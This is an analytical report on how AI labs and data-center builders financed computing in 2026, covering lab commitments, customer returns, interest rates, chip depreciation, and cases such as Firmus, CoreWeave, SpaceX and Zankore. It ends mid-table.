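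Anthropic's total commitments may understate its costs. The company estimated that it would make another $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments not included in the total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). If all of these payments fell due by the end of 2030, it would need $60 billion to $70 billion more revenue a year to keep its margin.

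Anthropic could also pay less than the total. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that Anthropic could not cancel about 70 percent, by value, of the $630 billion of computing contracts in the first filing, which leaves some room to cut the other 30 percent or so. Part of the spending may also buy equipment whose cost Anthropic would deduct from profit over several years.

The same calculation doesn't work for OpenAI because it has no positive margin. Its computing commitments total about $750 billion by the end of the decade, according to 박, or roughly $180 billion a year. Even if OpenAI spent all its revenue on computing, its sales would have to more than triple to cover those payments. Its cash would cover less than nine months of them.

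So far, investors have favored the lab with better results. They bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares in November, while OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round.

Anthropic's accounts show fast growth and a positive adjusted margin, yet banks demanded a Broadcom guarantee. If expected earnings alone determined whether a lab could borrow, Anthropic should have been able to do so on its own. One explanation is that lenders care mostly about what happens if things go badly, because they get back only their money plus interest even if revenue grows tenfold, while shareholders benefit from the growth. At the end of September, Anthropic's customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue, less than it takes in during a single quarter. The labs may therefore have good prospects and still find loans scarce.

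### Whether customers earn their money back

The labs' revenue comes from customers who will keep paying only if AI saves or earns them more than they spend on it. Hock Tan complained that companies experiment with AI without working out where it is worth the money.

Some companies report large gains. Sacra gives the example of the consulting firm PwC, which used Claude to shorten an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. But PwC sells such projects to clients and has good reason to publicize the successful ones.

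Even a real gain in speed pays only if the company uses it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company spends $10 million a year on programmers and $1 million on AI, and releases 25 percent more software. It could release as much as before with 20 percent fewer programmers and save $2 million, twice the AI bill. If it keeps all its programmers and nobody wants the extra software, it loses the $1 million. As Lip-Bu Tan suggested, the return depends on whether the company changes how it works.

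Other benefits are harder to count. A company can use AI to repair old code or build tools for its own staff, and neither brings in revenue directly.

Customers' spending offers indirect evidence. At the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous year, compared with 950 a year before. About 250 had paid more than $10 million. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, a net revenue retention of about 900 percent.

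A ninefold increase in spending is hard to explain by small pilots alone. A company that learned nothing from its first $10 of tokens probably wouldn't buy $90 more. But businesses can overspend for a year or two on a technology they are afraid to miss, and the increase may include many large trials as well as routine work. Renewals during a budget cut would be better evidence that customers find AI worth the money. Most of Anthropic's customers could reduce their spending quickly, since usage-based charges brought in 79 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

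Some large buyers already move between labs. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes software for lawyers, shifted much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic released a competing legal product. Such switching lowers one lab's revenue without reducing what AI earns as a whole. It may partly explain OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn, since Anthropic's annualized revenue kept rising in October.

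### Cheaper Chinese models and falling costs

Even customers who get good value from AI may pay the labs less for it, because Chinese companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek let other firms adapt their open models. The programming tool Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sacra. The American company Fireworks runs the newer Kimi K3 on computers in the United States for customers who worry about where their data goes.

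These models limit what a frontier lab can charge for ordinary work. Anthropic charges $10 per million output tokens for Sonnet 5.5, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1, so customers do pay more for ability when they need it. The risk for the labs is in tasks where a cheap model is "good enough", as Lip-Bu Tan put it, and such tasks should become more common as cheap models improve. But a company that runs Kimi still needs chips, so a shift to open models would hurt the labs and their lenders more than it would hurt chipmakers.

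The labs can also lower their costs. More efficient models and the reuse of stored inputs reduce the computing each request needs, according to Sacra, and competition pushes labs to pass some of the savings on to customers. Lower prices make AI worth using for more tasks.

If a lab halved its prices and customers kept using models of the same ability, use would have to double to keep revenue level. Customers who move to better models soften the effect, because the average price they pay falls more slowly than the price of older models. Falling costs can also hurt a lab that has signed long leases on chips. When the savings come from newer chips, competitors can lower their prices while the lab keeps paying its old rent. Savings from better software do help the lab, because it gets more work out of the chips it already rents.

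So far, growth in use has more than made up for lower prices at Anthropic. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but total revenue rose by $5.4 billion. Other changes, mainly higher usage, must therefore have added about $6 billion. OpenAI also cut prices aggressively before its revenue jumped in the third quarter, though new models and its push into AI agents also contributed. Its revenue has been flat since then, so low prices do not guarantee growth.

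Data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, show that use and revenue can diverge. In one week in August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ninth, even though Anthropic took in more revenue than OpenAI that quarter. OpenRouter cautions that token counts do not translate directly into users or spending. It also handles only part of the market, and agents can use many tokens on a task that earns their owner very little. Anthropic's accounts are better evidence, but they cover a period when computing was scarce, and labs will probably have to cut prices further once more data centers open.

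## How much higher interest rates add to the cost of computing

Reporters linked Tan's Singapore warning to rising bond yields. Higher rates could explain much of the warning if interest makes up a large part of the cost of computing, because a rise of a few percentage points would then make many data centers unprofitable. If interest is a small part of the cost, lenders' doubts about AI matter more.

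### Interest rates and credit spreads in 2026

The Fed raised its main interest rate in September, for the first time since 2023. In October it held the rate at 3.75 to 4 percent, although annual inflation was 3.7 percent, above its 2 percent target (Gioino, 2026, *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms*). By late November, traders were almost certain of another quarter-point rise on 9 December (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Bond Buyers Are Pulling the 10-Year Treasury Yield Lower*).

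That rate applies to overnight loans, but AI builders borrow for years, so the yield on ten-year US government bonds is a better guide to their costs. This yield is the yearly return a buyer earns at the current price. It was 5.29 percent on 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury Yields Fell as the Fed Held Rates Steady in October* (2026). On 14 October, two days after the Singapore panel, it briefly passed 5.30 percent. By 27 November it had fallen to 4.94 percent, still well above the starting point of about 4.36 percent used in 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Climbs Back Above 5% After Fed Decision* (2026) to measure its rise.

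Long-term yields rose in 2026 to their highest level in two decades. *Analysis-Fed highlights economic strength but muddies outlook for Treasuries* (Chavez-Dreyfuss and Matthews, 2026) attributes this to strong growth, stubborn inflation and worry about US government deficits. These factors raise borrowing costs for a supermarket chain as much as for a data center operator.

The average credit spread on bonds from companies with good credit ratings was still in the high 70s of basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) at the end of November, according to *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026). Brill manages such bonds at Invesco, an investment firm that may own some of the AI builders' debt. Adding that spread to the Treasury yield gives a yield of about 5.7 percent on a typical ten-year corporate bond.

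Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) cited a Bank of America analyst's estimate that spreads on hyperscalers' ten-year debt had widened by about 50 basis points since January, compared with roughly 20 for high-quality industrial companies outside AI. The extra interest that AI builders pay had therefore grown by about 0.3 percentage points.

Weaker companies pay far more, and the price depends heavily on what the lender can claim if something goes wrong.

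| Debt | Date in 2026 | Yearly rate or yield |
|---|---|---|
| US government, ten years | 27 November | 4.94% |
| Anthropic's chip SPV, larger senior layer | June | 5.75% |
| Anthropic's chip SPV, junior layer | June | 8.5% |
| Applied Digital, junk bonds for a data center | June | 7% |
| CoreWeave, planned loan backed by customer contracts | November | 7–7.5% |
| Average junk bond | mid-October | 8.41% |
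| CoreWeave, unsecured bonds when issued | June | 9.675% |
| The same CoreWeave bonds | mid-October | about 15% |

Junk bonds are issued by companies with weak credit ratings. The average comes from EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). Bonds from Oracle and SpaceX fell in the middle of the table. In August, *Hyperscaler bond yields climb while Nvidia default insurance hits record* (Mark, 2026), a post on a small finance blog, reported yields of about 7.8 percent on Oracle's long-dated notes and 7.3 percent on SpaceX's 30-year bonds.

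CoreWeave still pays the original 9.675 percent on its June bonds (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny*, 2026). The 15 percent yield is what investors buying those bonds second-hand would earn, and roughly what CoreWeave would have to offer on new ones. Its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, told analysts in November that the parent company did not plan to sell more unsecured debt through 2027 "at current yields". The planned loan backed by customer contracts would cost about half as much as the junk bonds (Dina, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, 2026). Both debts come from the same company in the same month, so most of the gap reflects the lender's claim on customers' payments, and hardly any the level of interest rates.

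Interest rates on this kind of debt also rise and fall quickly. Applied Digital, which builds data centers, raised $1.59 billion in June for a site that CoreWeave will use. It paid 7 percent, down from 10 percent the previous November, according to *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026).

### The yearly cost of a gigawatt

A standard formula gives the equal yearly payment that repays a loan:

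**yearly payment = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)**

P is the amount borrowed, r is the yearly interest rate as a decimal (0.06 for 6 percent), and n is the number of years. The term (1 + r)^−n is the value today of one dollar received in n years.

The annual payment on a two-year loan of $100 at 10 percent is $57.62. In the first year, $10 of that is interest and $47.62 repays the loan, so $52.38 is still owed. In the second year, interest on the $52.38 is $5.24, and the two add up to $57.62.

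This example uses one gigawatt of computing, with $35 billion of chips and network equipment that last five years and $15 billion of buildings and power equipment that last 20. The $15 billion is an assumption. The $35 billion is the amount Broadcom's June deal raised for slightly more than a gigawatt, as 李 reported in *博通联手阿波罗、黑石打造350亿美元AI融资平台，Anthropic成首个大客户*. In *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单，“AI闭环”越滚越多？*, 张 of Wallstreetcn used the same ratio to estimate that Broadcom's planned 20 gigawatts could mean $700 billion of chip purchases.

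| Interest rate | Equipment life | Equipment, $ billion a year | Buildings, $ billion a year | Total, $ billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5 years | 8.3 | 1.3 | 9.6 |
| 9% | 5 years | 9.0 | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| 15% | 5 years | 10.4 | 2.4 | 12.8 |
| 6% | 6 years | 7.1 | 1.3 | 8.4 |
| 6% | 4 years | 10.1 | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| 6% | 3 years | 13.1 | 1.3 | 14.4 |

Raising the interest rate by three percentage points adds $1 billion a year, or about 11 percent, to the cost of computing. Losing one year of equipment life adds $1.8 billion, or about 19 percent. The interest rate would have to rise from 6 percent to a little over 11 percent to add as much.

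Interest is a small part of the cost of chips because they wear out or become obsolete quickly, so the owner has to repay the loan within a few years. At 6 percent, the owner pays $41.5 billion for the equipment over five years, including $6.5 billion in interest. Interest on a 20-year building has much longer to build up.

Treasury yields rose by about 0.7 percentage points, according to 24/7 Wall St. If an AI builder's borrowing costs rose by the same amount, the yearly cost of this gigawatt would go up by about $0.23 billion, or 2.4 percent. A 10 percent increase in the price of the equipment would add $0.83 billion. Because memory prices soared over the past year, hardware prices have probably raised the cost of data centers more than interest rates have.

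Anthropic's accounts show that it spent about 58 cents of each dollar of third-quarter revenue on computing and infrastructure, and had an adjusted margin of 15 percent. If the cost of all that computing rose by the same proportion as in the example, the 0.7-point rise would cut the margin to between 13 and 14 percent, the three-point rise would cut it to about 9 percent, and losing a year of chip life would cut it to about 4 percent. The actual effects would be smaller, because computing bills also include electricity, staff and repairs.

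For a company that owns only the buildings, yearly cost rises by about 26 percent when the interest rate goes from 6 to 9 percent. The life of the tenant's chips doesn't affect this increase unless the tenant leaves. Data-center developers are therefore much more exposed to interest rates than the labs and cloud companies that own or lease the chips.

### How long AI chips keep their value

A chip can run for many years and still lose most of its value early, because newer chips do the same work with less electricity. The table lists each chip's economic life, which is the time over which its revenue covers its cost.

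The companies that buy the most chips have disagreed in their accounts about how long servers last. In 2025 Amazon shortened the accounting life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened the life of its servers to five and a half years. Late that year Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused the big cloud companies of overstating their profits by assuming their equipment would last too long. He thought two to three years was more realistic because Nvidia releases new chips so often. Nvidia replied that its customers use four to six years because older chips remain heavily used for that long.

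The choice of period makes a large difference to reported profit. A company that spreads $35 billion evenly over six years deducts $5.8 billion a year, compared with $8.75 billion a year over four.

Burry and Nvidia could both be partly right, because a chip that is still in use may earn much less than it used to. If the market rent for this gigawatt's equipment falls by 25 percent every year, the owner has to collect $13.2 billion in the first year to recover $35 billion at 6 percent over five years. By the fifth year the rent will be only $4.2 billion, even though the chips have been in use the whole time. An owner who counted on a steady $8.3 billion a year would lose heavily.

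Lenders have mostly avoided relying on what chips will be worth after five years. The rent on Broadcom's June deal repays the senior debt in full within that time, so the lenders depend on resale value only if Anthropic defaults, in which case Broadcom's guarantee applies. According to Brill, credit investors increasingly want loans repaid even faster. These short repayment periods show caution, but they are weak evidence that chips last only five years, because a careful lender would choose a loan shorter than the asset's life anyway.

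The shortage of computing has kept existing chips valuable for now, as the high prices Anthropic paid for short-term capacity suggest. But if the wafer shortage ends in 2028 or 2029, as Hock Tan predicted, equipment that arrives in 2027 will be only one or two years old when plentiful new chips start to push rental prices down. Chip-backed loans would then become riskier just as the industry needed more of them.

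Even lenders that finance buildings have asked for this kind of protection. Meta owns 20 percent of a data-center venture in Louisiana and has guaranteed the property's value up to a threshold of about $28 billion, which declines over time, EconoTimes reported from Meta's accounts. Meta's leases there don't begin until 2029.

### Smaller loans, refinancing and share prices

Higher rates also reduce how much a developer can borrow against the same rent. In the example, annual rent of $1.3 billion, which equals the yearly cost of the buildings at 6 percent, supports a loan of $15 billion. At 9 percent the same rent supports only $11.9 billion, and the developer has to raise the other $3.1 billion from shareholders or from lenders willing to take more risk. That rate increase reduces the five-year equipment loan by $2.7 billion, or less than 8 percent, compared with 20 percent for the buildings.

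Most lenders also want the rent to exceed the loan payments by some margin. If a bank raises the rent it requires from 1.2 times the payment to 1.5 times, it will lend 20 percent less against the same rent, even at an unchanged interest rate. Lenders may well be tightening in this way, since Reuters reported that they were testing borrowers' cash flows against economic downturns and studying when large customers could cut or end their commitments. Stricter requirements mostly affect developers and specialist cloud companies, whose borrowing depends on particular leases, whereas Amazon can borrow against its whole business.

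Refinancing is risky for borrowers whose loans fall due before their projects have earned back their cost. John Atkins, who covers corporate bonds at PitchBook, said investors disliked speculative debt that companies would have to refinance "at punishingly high rates" (Phillips and Peck, 2026, *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*).

CoreWeave is the clearest case. It owed about $46.9 billion at the end of September, and its third-quarter interest costs were $846 million, about four times its operating income of $207 million. Replacing $10 billion of debt at 9.675 percent with debt at 15 percent would add about $530 million a year in interest, nearly two thirds of its annualized third-quarter operating income. CoreWeave has ways to avoid this, including the cheaper contract-backed loan and about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits that it expects from customers by early 2027. Broadcom's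 SPVs have little refinancing risk because the rent steadily pays off their senior debt.

Interest rates matter to shareholders because most of the profit they hope for from AI is many years away. A profit of $100 in ten years is worth $38.60 today to an investor who wants a return of 10 percent a year, and $35.20 to one who wants 11 percent. Frontier labs are the most exposed because they rely on selling shares and expect their largest profits furthest in the future. CoreWeave's shares had fallen 35 percent in 2026 by early November, so to raise the same sum it would have needed to sell about 54 percent more shares than in January. 张 reported in June that even Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion by selling shares.

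### When lenders ration credit

Nervous lenders sometimes lend less, or nothing, to borrowers who are willing to pay a higher rate. Economists call this credit rationing. A very high rate drives away careful borrowers and makes it harder for the rest to repay, so a bank may earn more by lending to a few customers at 8 percent than to all applicants at 15 percent.

Missing information has a similar effect. Some investors who bid for the June debt could not see Anthropic's accounts beforehand, according to a Financial Times report that 张 relayed. It is hard to set a fair rate on a five-year loan without knowing the borrower's revenue.

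Many lenders also limit how much they put into one industry. Suppose an insurer has $100 billion and caps its holdings of AI debt at $10 billion. Once it reaches that cap, it won't buy more unless it changes its rule, even if a borrower offers another percentage point of interest or the Fed cuts rates.

There is fairly good evidence that limits like this began to matter in the autumn of 2026. Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) found in September that portfolio managers were rethinking how much of one industry they should own because so much more borrowing was coming, though they did not expect the big AI companies to default. Deals outside AI attracted bids for far more bonds than were on sale. In Reuters' November report, Chris Poggi, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray who works on such financings, said debt investors' books "have become full". Several sources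 told Reuters that some banks were now reluctant to finance new deals even when a leading technology company guaranteed them.

A guarantee removes much of the risk that the borrower fails, so reluctance to lend even with one suggests a limit on how much banks will lend. But the bankers were anonymous, spoke within days of a sharp fall in share prices, and may have been bargaining. The Korea Daily's *AI investment risk* (2026) described banks cutting back loans and charging higher rates at the same time, so the price of loans and the amount available are hard to separate in practice.

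Credit rationing affects borrowers with the weakest credit or the least information to offer lenders, here specialist cloud companies and independent developers. Large borrowers can also reach a lender's limit for the industry because they want to borrow so much. Goldman Sachs expects hyperscalers to issue $420 billion of debt in 2027, compared with about $250 billion in 2026.

### How much of the warning rests on rates

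AI borrowers did not have an easier time when Treasury yields fell, which suggests that high interest rates were not their main problem. The ten-year yield dropped by about a third of a percentage point in October, but CoreWeave's bonds were still yielding roughly 14 or 15 percent in November. On 5 November, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost $2.5 trillion of market value, the same day the ten-year yield touched its low for the month.

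Fear about AI can push government yields down, because investors who sell AI shares and bonds often buy Treasuries. Phillips and Peck saw signs of this on 14 October, when yields jumped on inflation news in the morning and fell back by the evening as CoreWeave's shares and bonds slumped. According to Tiarsmith, the Morgan Stanley strategist Matthew Hornbach expects a larger fall if AI investment disappoints and the Fed cuts rates deeply, with ten-year yields near 3.5 percent by the end of 2027. The government would then be able to borrow cheaply just when AI builders had the most trouble raising money.

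Higher interest rates add very little to the cost of computing for hyperscalers. Brill expects their combined free cash flow to bottom out at about minus $200 billion in 2027. If they borrowed the full $200 billion, an extra percentage point of interest would cost them $2 billion a year, while their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation have grown by $323 billion since the end of 2024. For labs that lease chips, the life of the equipment affects the cost more than any rate rise seen in 2026.

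Higher interest rates add more to the costs of developers and specialist cloud companies, which borrow heavily against long-lived buildings or have to refinance soon. Even for these companies, the general rise in rates explains only part of the increase in borrowing costs. The yield on CoreWeave's bonds rose by more than five points between June and October. If Treasury yields had risen by a full point over the same period, that would explain less than a fifth of the increase, and investors' opinion of CoreWeave and its customers would explain most of the rest. Lip-Bu Tan was right that the cost of capital had gone up for AI companies, but a large part of the increase, at least for the weaker ones, came from the risk lenders saw in them.

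## Whether AI builders have been refused money

On 9 October 2026, three days before the Singapore panel, the Australian company Firmus Technologies withdrew a $5 billion share offering that would have been the second-largest in the country's history. Firmus rents Nvidia chips to companies such as Meta and OpenAI, and it wanted the money for more servers. If a shortage of capital is holding back AI construction, other builders with customers and chips on order should also be failing to raise money, settling for less, or paying far more than they planned. Several companies had one of these problems between August and December, while others raised record sums.

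### Firmus and its $5 billion offering

Firmus began in 2019 as a bitcoin miner. It now buys Nvidia systems, installs them in data halls and rents out the computing power on take-or-pay contracts, under which customers pay whether or not they use it. In the year to June 2026, it lost $68.2 million on revenue of $50.8 million, according to *What Does Firmus Do?* (Sean, 2026). It was running about 46 megawatts of capacity, with another 865 megawatts under construction or planned.

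Firmus's asking price rose much faster than its business. In early August, investors including Nvidia and Blackstone put in $2 billion at a valuation above $10.5 billion, about double the figure four months earlier, according to *Nvidia-backed Firmus raises $2bn more, doubling its value to over $10.5bn* (Dina, 2026). In mid-September, the company was still using that valuation as the starting point for its offering, according to *Firmus seeks $5bn in its ASX float at a $10.5bn value* (Dina, 2026). By October, it wanted A$11 a share, which valued it at $30.6 billion, according to the Reuters report *Australian Nvidia-backed AI data centre operator Firmus scraps $5 billion IPO* (Murdoch and Chen, 2026). That is about 600 times its annual revenue.

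Critics objected to the valuation because Firmus had built only two of its seven planned sites, in Melbourne and Singapore. Two of the others, in Tasmania, had faced local opposition. Firmus also planned to borrow about $30 billion, and its shareholders would lose money before those lenders did. According to AAP's *Hero to zero* (2026), the bankers tried to save the sale by cutting the price to around A$8.25, a figure two Australian newspapers attributed to anonymous sources.

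Investors may also have struggled to judge how much business Firmus had already won. Sean found a figure of $19.4 billion for future contracts in the directors' letter in Firmus's accounts, while the figure in the offer document was reportedly $72.8 billion. The two figures may cover different things, but a buyer paying 600 times revenue would want to know which one to use.

The evidence suggests that investors were unwilling to pay the asking price. At A$8.25 a share, Firmus would still have been worth about $23 billion, more than twice its August valuation. The board said that "the terms on which the offer could proceed" did not reflect the strength of the business, which implies that the company could have sold some shares on those terms. But a board has reason to describe a failed offering this way, and the published accounts don't show how many shares investors would have bought at any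 price.

Accepting a lower price would have left Firmus's existing owners with a smaller share of the company. For their $5 billion, new shareholders would have received about 16 percent of the company at the $30.6 billion valuation, but about 32 percent at August's valuation.

On the day of the withdrawal, Firmus was talking to its existing investors about a private deal worth $2 billion to $3 billion, possibly combining shares and debt, according to TMTPost's *据称Firmus在搁置IPO计划后寻求融资至多30亿美元*. Those investors had planned to buy about half of the public offering, or roughly $2.5 billion. The private deal was therefore about as large as their half, and Firmus was still missing the money it had hoped to raise from everyone else. Later in October, The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Back GPU Cloud Provider Firmus After Investors Balk* reported that Nvidia was discussing an investment of hundreds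 of millions of dollars. Firmus was still looking for private money in mid-November.

A dispute over price can become a shortage of money if it lasts too long. Firmus has committed to buy $8.3 billion of chips for a site in Batam, Indonesia, with up to $550 million of prepayments due by December. That is almost eleven times its revenue for the year to June. Customers who have signed up for the computing will start paying only after the chips are running.

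Firmus is the closest case to the one Hock Tan described, because it has customers and a chip order but is short of cash. The Batam order is very small, at about 1 percent of what the four largest cloud companies expect to spend in 2026.

### Share sales and funding rounds elsewhere

Other data-center companies were raising money in the same weeks. On 9 September NextDC, another Australian operator, was raising A$1.1 billion, its third fundraising since April (Stan, 2026, *NextDC raises A$1.1bn in convertible notes*). Later that month the AI cloud company Nscale (2026) announced it had raised $3.36 billion before a planned stock market listing. The investment firm Third Point led the deal.

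Both companies sold convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Investors who are unsure what a company is worth can keep the loan if its shares do badly. Buyers of Firmus's shares would not have had that protection. These two deals therefore don't prove that either company could have sold ordinary shares at the price it wanted.

In August, Intel sold about $20 billion of shares, four times the size of the Firmus offering. Intel was easier to fund because its shares were already listed and it had more orders than it could fill. But it makes chips rather than building data centers for rent, so the sale shows only that shareholders would pay to relieve a hardware shortage.

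Anthropic is a better comparison because it owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computing. In November, when AI shares fell sharply, it sold $81 billion of shares, about 16 times what Firmus had asked for. That makes a general refusal to put money into AI unlikely, although investors who committed so much to Anthropic may have had less left for smaller companies.

OpenAI, by contrast, has not yet completed its $20 billion funding round. As with Firmus, it is unclear whether investors won't buy at all or want a lower price. The round isn't urgent, since OpenAI's cash would last almost three years at the spending rate it expected for 2026. But its payments for computing are due to grow a great deal, so it will need investors again well before the end of the decade.

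### The chips for SpaceX and Oracle

SpaceX got its money sooner than expected. In early October, the Financial Times reported that the company was in early talks to borrow about $40 billion for Nvidia chips, including $10 billion from banks, and that the deal would close in 2027 (relayed in Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *SpaceX, Adding It Up*).

By 26 October SpaceX had commitments for the full $40 billion. *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Leasing Deal with Private Credit Players* (Miller, 2026) reported that Apollo had agreed to buy the chips in stages and lease them to SpaceX for about five years. Apollo and Goldman Sachs led the financing, and affiliates of BlackRock and KKR also committed money. The deal closed in late November at $44 billion, according to *SpaceX turns to Apollo and Goldman Sachs for record Nvidia GPU financing* (Udinmwen, 2026).

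The final terms, which SpaceX filed on 4 December, cover up to $51.3 billion of equipment. SpaceX pays 15 percent of the cost upfront, about $7.7 billion, and the lease finances the rest at a fixed rate of about 8.28 percent. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting*, noted that October's commitment letter had described quarterly rent but no upfront payment.

The change may have come about because the lenders wanted more protection after AI shares fell in November, or because SpaceX wanted more chips than the lenders were willing to fund alone. Either way, the lenders supplied slightly more than they had promised in October.

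Lenders charged SpaceX close to the average junk-bond rate, even though all three major rating agencies consider it a good credit risk. The rate was about 2.6 percentage points above that of a typical ten-year bond from a company with a good rating, which adds roughly $1.1 billion in interest on $43.6 billion in the first year. Some of this premium probably compensates lenders for promising money in advance and for holding a private lease that they can't easily sell, so it shouldn't all be attributed to fear of AI.

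If all the equipment arrived at once, SpaceX would owe about $12.5 billion in rent in the first year, on top of the upfront payment. Most of that would repay the cost of the chips, because the lease balance is paid off in 19 equal quarterly installments. A company with less cash might have bought fewer chips on these terms, but SpaceX has not announced any cuts to its plans.

Oracle's search for money is much harder to follow, and it is unclear whether lenders refused it. Scott (2026) reports in *Broadcom, Oracle and SpaceX Seek Tens of Billions in Private Credit* that Oracle was looking for private credit to buy chips at the same time as Broadcom and SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors' December article lists AI hardware loans that had closed and others that were still pending, and Oracle appears in neither list. A private loan can take months to arrange and may never be announced, so Oracle's absence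 is poor evidence that lenders said no.

### A loan that banks could not sell

In September, five banks including Citi and ING agreed to lend up to $3.1 billion to Zankore, a new company that plans to rent out Nvidia chips in Indonesia (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia-backed Zankore raises a $3.1bn loan to buy Nvidia GPUs for Indonesia*). The banks promised the whole sum and planned to sell parts of it to other lenders. They had hoped to finish by the end of October. In early December they were still trying, according to Faisal (2026) in *Banks Balk at $3.1 Billion Nvidia-Backed AI Chip Loan as Syndication Stalls*, which relayed Bloomberg's reporting.

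Nvidia's promised support was supposed to make the loan easy to sell. For six years, Nvidia would buy any computing capacity that Zankore couldn't sell, up to 100 megawatts. However, the two companies had not settled the exact terms, and Zankore had not signed the final financial model that lenders required, according to CFi.CN's *英伟达31亿AI芯片贷款销售遇阻 背书仍未敲定* (2026).

The banks leading the sale also need a license from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, before they can continue. Hindustan Times' *$3.1 billion AI chip loan backed by Nvidia stalls amid scrutiny* (2026) linked the delay to questions about compliance with those controls. The rating agency S&P has said it might lower Nvidia's AA rating because of concerns about management and governance. A downgrade would make any Nvidia promise slightly less valuable.

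These problems make Zankore a weak example of a capital shortage. A lender with plenty of money would still hesitate if it didn't know whether the chips could legally reach Indonesia or exactly what Nvidia would pay for. Raising the interest rate, a little over 7 percent at late-2026 rates, would not settle either question.

CFi.CN also reported that Asian banks had become more cautious about AI debt in general, so the loan might have sold slowly even without the licensing problem. If the license is granted, Nvidia signs, and other banks still don't want the debt, Zankore will become much better evidence for Hock Tan's view.

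### Money that depends on a condition

In August, Nvidia announced a much larger promise to OpenAI, a $105 billion guarantee for PORTS-Pike, a data-center campus under construction in Ohio. OpenAI agreed to use only Nvidia equipment there. In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the guarantee would apply only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment were under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

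This makes the guarantee less useful to a project that lenders have turned down, because the project needs financing before Nvidia will take on the risk. Lenders and Nvidia could avoid this by signing at the same time, each on condition that the other does too. Separately, SB Energy, which is developing the power plants for the campus, is still waiting for a government funding agreement. If a delay in funding makes the plants late, the campus will be short of electricity.

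Some loans are available only while investors remain confident. The data-center company Core Scientific has borrowed $925 million for just under a year. It can borrow another $200 million only if its stock-market value is at least $3 billion when it asks, Cape Fear Advisors found in the company's filings. A fall in its share price could therefore prevent it from borrowing the extra $200 million and also make selling new shares more expensive.

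Fermi, which is developing a campus called Project Matador, pays effective rates of 12.3 to 16.9 percent on loans for turbines and other equipment. Its only agreement with a tenant is a nonbinding letter of intent. Fermi did find lenders, and because the project has no firm customer, the high rates are weak evidence that sound projects are short of money.

None of the reports on these companies describes a builder cancelling a data center because it couldn't raise the money. The trouble so far has mostly been delay, high rates and abandoned asking prices. But refusals are easy to miss, because a developer has no reason to announce that banks turned it down, and some projects probably end before anyone outside the company hears about them.

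### Whether AI is crowding out other borrowers

If AI builders were using up the available money, other borrowers should also find it harder to raise funds, which economists call crowding out. The bond market showed little sign of this in the autumn of 2026, when investors grew picky about AI debt but still bid heavily for other companies' bonds. Credit spreads for industrial companies outside AI had widened since January, but by less than half as much as those for the big cloud companies.

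Crowding out could explain some of the increase for industrial companies. AI investment may also raise everyone's interest rates by adding to economic growth, though it is only one of several causes. But AI companies' spreads have widened much more than everyone else's, which would not have happened if money were short everywhere. Lenders seem to be limiting their exposure to AI in particular.

AI borrowers are more likely to crowd one another out. In early October, Broadcom, Oracle and SpaceX were all seeking tens of billions of dollars of private credit. Apollo helped fund Anthropic's chips in June and SpaceX's in November. Nvidia's plan to raise more than $500 billion for its customers relies on six named finance firms, four of which also belong to the group behind the SpaceX lease, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

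The filings don't show whether the SpaceX lease counts towards Nvidia's $500 billion. If it does, adding the two sums would count the same money twice. Even if it doesn't, the same firms would have to supply much of both sums, and a small company like Firmus or Zankore may have to wait while those firms deal with larger borrowers.

Central banks have looked at AI finance mainly as a risk to the financial system. In November, the US Federal Reserve put banks' exposure to AI at nearly $1 trillion. That figure and the Fed's debt totals measure what lenders have already put at risk, and they would be much lower if lenders had been refusing most AI projects. In August, the Bank for International Settlements warned that a sudden pullback could happen in the future. Such a pullback would affect many borrowers at once, including some that had no trouble raising money in 2026.

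### Which borrowers had trouble

CoreWeave's loans show how much interest rates depend on who backs the debt. In March, it borrowed $8.5 billion at an effective rate of 7 percent, secured on equipment that serves Meta. In August, it borrowed $2.6 billion with its own guarantee at 11 percent. General interest rates rose between the two loans, but by far less than four percentage points, so most of the difference is probably because lenders trust Meta more than CoreWeave.

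The August loan also covered only 70 percent of the cost of the chips, compared with 85 percent for SpaceX. With $1 billion of its own cash, a company could buy about $6.7 billion of chips on SpaceX's terms but only $3.3 billion on CoreWeave's. By lending a smaller share of the cost, lenders can halve what a weaker company builds without refusing it a loan.

The table sorts the main cases by type of borrower. It includes Amazon's new convertible notes, which carry only 0.75 percent interest because buyers also get the right to exchange them for shares.

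| Type of borrower | Company | What it sought | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large established company | Intel | about $20 billion of shares | sold in August |
| | Amazon | convertible notes | sold at 0.75% |
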